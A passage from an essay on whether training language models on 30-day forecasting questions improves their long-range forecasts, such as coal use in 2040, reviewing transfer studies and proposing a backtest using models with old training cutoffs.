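Kordi and colleagues trained models only to imitate correct answers, but the evidence from other training methods is also mixed. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that RL on easier problems failed to carry over to harder ones, while models trained on harder problems could still solve easy ones. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) found that the difficulty of the training problems mattered less with on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and learns from a teacher model's probabilities for each word. Training on grade-school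 problems and on very hard ones produced final average scores within two percentage points of each other. The teacher guides every word, whether or not the student gets the answer right, but no teacher is known to be worth copying on the coal question.

### A hard question is not a late one

Even if these studies had found perfect transfer from easy to hard questions, they would not settle the coal question, because all of their hard questions are ones that models or people often get wrong but somebody can already answer. Toner similarly distinguishes questions that have a definite answer from questions that are easy to check. Her example is whether a certain chemical reaction will work, which has a definite answer that only an experiment can reveal.

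Difficulty and delay can occur separately, as the table shows.

| | Answer available now | Answer available in 2041 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | What is 7 × 8? | Will the world burn any coal in 2040? |
| Difficult | A competition mathematics problem | Will it burn less than half as much as in 2025? |

More thought can solve a mathematics problem completely. But if all the evidence available in 2026 supports a 10% chance for the coal question, even a perfect forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.09, and lowering it would take information that doesn't exist yet.

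Hard algebra problems use the same rules as easy ones, but long-range forecasts require different knowledge from short-range ones, not just more of the same skill. An electricity forecast for next month depends mostly on current stocks, the weather and announcements already made, while one for 2040 depends on which power stations get built and what batteries cost in the meantime.

Finally, although Sun and colleagues withheld the hard answers from the training rewards, they decided when to stop training by checking accuracy on 500 other problems from all five levels, including the hard ones. A developer training on 30-day questions can't check forecasts about 2040 this way, so they can't know to stop training when those forecasts start to get worse.

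### Evidence from forecasting itself

The best evidence that calibration carries over to other subjects comes from OpenForecaster, the small model that Chandak and colleagues trained on questions from the news. They tested it without news articles on short factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and a broad exam (MMLU-Pro). On all three, its stated probabilities matched its accuracy better than they had before training. The researchers suggest that a developer could use these probabilities to make the model answer "I do not know" whenever it gives its own answer less than a 10% chance of being correct.

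This is real transfer, since none of the three tests involves predicting events. But a model can do better on them by judging more accurately what it remembers or can work out. That skill would help with the parts of a coal forecast that depend on known facts, such as the age of China's power stations, but it would help much less with estimating how far the next fifteen years could depart from current trends.

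Other skills transferred less well, even between two types of forecasting question. Chandak and colleagues trained one model on 20,000 yes-or-no questions and another on 20,000 open-ended ones, then tested both on open-ended questions. On their version of the Brier score, where higher is better, open-ended training raised the score from −0.009 to 0.086, while yes-or-no training raised it only to 0.004. Changing the form of the question removed most of the benefit, so we can't assume that the benefit would survive a change from questions answered within 30 days to questions answered after fifteen years.

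OpenForecaster kept its lead over the untrained model through all four months of its test, May to August 2025, although both became less accurate in the later months. The researchers supplied news up to a month before each question resolved, so the later questions were further from the training data but didn't require forecasting much further ahead. The result shows that the skill lasted for a few months after training, but it doesn't show that the skill works at long range.

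Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare forecast horizons more directly in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*. They trained models to research American companies and predict their returns between 1 and 126 trading days (about six months) ahead. A forecast scores zero if its direction is wrong and up to 100 if its direction is right, depending on how close it is to the actual return. The table compares their best trained model with GLM-5.3, a general model without this training.

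| Model | 1–10 trading days | 21–126 trading days |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, 30 billion parameters | 56.4 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 48.9 | 57.4 |

Anyone who chose between the two models by their short-range scores would have picked the one that scored lower at longer range. However, the training included all the horizons, so the study doesn't test transfer from short to long. GLM-5.3 also came out in August 2026, after many of the outcomes, so its training data may have included some of them. It averaged 52.4 over the whole test but only 28.1 on the most recent period, as one would expect if earlier outcomes had leaked into its training data. Such leakage could explain the reversal.

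Rankings can also change when the horizon shifts by only days. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) compares models' estimates of upcoming economic statistics with the consensus of professional forecasters. Scoring forecasts from the day before each release, instead of the models' final forecasts, lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from −0.029 to −0.132, below that of a simple statistical formula. The top two models also swapped places, but the difference between them was within the margin of error.

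None of these studies trained a model only on short-range forecasts and then scored it on forecasts years ahead. The strategy-game and measles experiments by Merrill and colleagues come closest, because the models that forecast best at short range tended to do worst at long range. But the experiments compared existing models and didn't test the effect of training.

### Two models that agree about next month

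Scores on short-range questions can't distinguish between models that differ only in their long-range forecasts. Suppose two models give the same probability to every question that resolves within 30 days but disagree on the coal question. One gives it 40% because it predicts that cheap batteries will close most of China's coal plants in the 2030s. The other gives it 5% because it predicts that governments will protect those plants. The two models will get identical scores on the 30-day questions, however many there are and however they resolve, so training on those questions gives no reason to prefer either model.

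Real models seldom agree so exactly, so a difference about 2040 might show up slightly in forecasts for next month. But the trace can be very faint. Suppose both models expect coal use to fall by about 1% a year, with random variation of 3% in a typical year. The first model is certain of the trend. The second thinks the trend itself could be wrong, with a standard deviation of four percentage points a year. If σ is the yearly variation and s the uncertainty about the trend, the variance of the change in coal use after t years is roughly

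σ²t + s²t².

For the first model, s is zero. For the second, uncertainty about the trend accounts for about 13% of the variance after 30 days and 96% after 15 years. The table shows the resulting forecasts, assuming percentage changes are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale.

| Question | Model certain of the trend | Model unsure of the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Will coal use fall by more than 1% in the next 30 days? | 14% | 16% |
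| Will it be below half its 2025 level in 2040? | Nearly 0% | 19% |

It would take about 7,000 independent questions like the monthly one to tell the two apart by their Brier scores. In practice, the model's assumptions from earlier training would determine the 2040 forecast, and the rewards would hardly change those assumptions.

A similar problem arises with people. In 2022 a forecasting tournament asked 169 subject experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity over both short and very long periods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* examined the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved. It found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on those questions and how high they thought the risks were by 2100, so short-range accuracy didn't favour either side of the argument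 about long-range risks.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it may seem, because experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and 38 questions can't reliably rank people who differ little in skill. The result shows that the more accurate forecasters didn't converge on one view about 2100, as they might have if the same skill worked for both short-range and long-range questions. It doesn't show that short-range skill is useless at long range, because nobody knows yet whose views about 2100 are right.

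Discussion didn't settle the disagreement either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of debate, with rewards for sharing the best arguments, hardly changed either group's views. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, and the institute plans to use them to compare accuracy over a few years with accuracy over eight.

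The resolved questions also show that a short-range test can reward caution. Individual forecasters failed to beat programs that predicted no change or extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions were about slow-moving figures or unlikely events that didn't happen. Yet both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%.

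### Will research judgement lag behind coding?

Some AI researchers apply this argument to their own work and expect models to remain much worse at choosing research directions than at programming. A test can show within minutes whether code works, but it may take years to learn whether a research idea was worth pursuing, and even peer review is a poor guide to that. They argue that rewards from AI judges, human preferences or simulated research can't replace the missing feedback, so models that excel at engineering may keep proposing poor experiments.

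However, models may be improving at such work without anyone noticing. For example, in the research-reproduction task described earlier, twelve models had to repeat a 2018 AI safety experiment in which two programs argue before a judge about which digit an image shows, revealing a few pixels at a time. The researcher who set the task listed 14 requirements for a correct version and gave each model three attempts.

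The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, but almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed when judged only as right or wrong, so success seemed to appear suddenly. GPT-4 built neither the judge nor the game correctly. The version o3 wrote looked mostly right but had subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the two opponents cooperate. Someone who asks each new model for a research idea and rejects it every time could miss the same kind of steady progress.

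This is a good objection to inferring a lack of progress from repeated failures. It is weaker evidence about research judgement, because the task was to reproduce an experiment that somebody had already chosen, carried out and published. The researcher could write 14 requirements because the right result was known. A list of requirements for a promising new idea would itself be an opinion, and the AI Security Institute's warning that approval doesn't show correctness would apply to it.

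The two sides may both be right about different parts of research. Researchers can often find out in days or weeks whether an experiment runs and whether its result holds up when repeated, so training can improve those skills directly. Whether a whole line of work will matter in ten years is closer to the coal question. Researchers publish many thousands of papers every year, though, and a model with an old cutoff could predict which of them later work would build on. Many of those outcomes would depend on one another because of fashions in the field, but they would still provide far more examples than world coal consumption does.

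### A test that researchers could run now

Researchers don't have to wait until 2041 to find out whether short-range training helps at longer range. Models that have read only old text make a direct test possible:

1. Take a model whose training text ends in January 2013.
2. Train it with RL on questions from 2013 that resolved within 30 days, supplying only news from before each forecast.
3. Give the trained and untrained versions the same news up to January 2014.
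4. Ask both versions the same questions at four horizons: 30 days, one year, three years and five years.
5. Score all the forecasts against what happened, then repeat with later models and starting dates.

The main result would be the share of the improvement that carries over to longer-range forecasts. If training lowers the Brier score by 20% at 30 days and by 5% at three years, a quarter of the improvement has carried over. A negative share at five years would mean that short-range training had made the forecasts at that range worse.

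Three comparisons would make the result easier to interpret. The first is with a program that only adjusts the untrained model's probabilities, fitted to the same 30-day questions. If it does as well as the trained model at three years, nothing beyond calibration has carried over. The second is with a model trained on one-year questions, which would show how much a developer loses by using only quick answers. The third is with a rule that predicts no change. The questions should ask for numerical ranges as well as yes-or-no answers, because Merrill and colleagues found that yes-or-no questions can hide exaggerated growth forecasts.

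The length of the available history limits the test's precision. The table assumes that forecasting starts in January 2014 and that score differences for questions from the same period have a correlation of 0.05, as in the earlier example. The last column gives the smallest forecast error that the test could detect at two standard errors when the true chance is 30%.

| Horizon | Separate periods by October 2026 | Equivalent independent questions, at most | Smallest detectable error |
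|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12 | 240 | 12 percentage points |
| 3 years | 4 | 80 | 20 percentage points |
| 5 years | 2 | 40 | 29 percentage points |

The one-year result could therefore be fairly informative, while the five-year result would reveal only large effects. The five-year result could still show whether training on quick answers makes a model badly overconfident about the more distant future. A developer would want to know that before trusting the model's forecast for 2040.

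Model size also limits the test, because even the largest models in Kelly and colleagues' monthly series are only half the size of OpenForecaster. If short-range training didn't improve their forecasts three years ahead, they might have been too weak to learn general forecasting skills, or the skills might not carry over that far. Testing models of several sizes would help to distinguish these explanations. If the benefit grew with size, that would suggest that larger models could carry over more skill.
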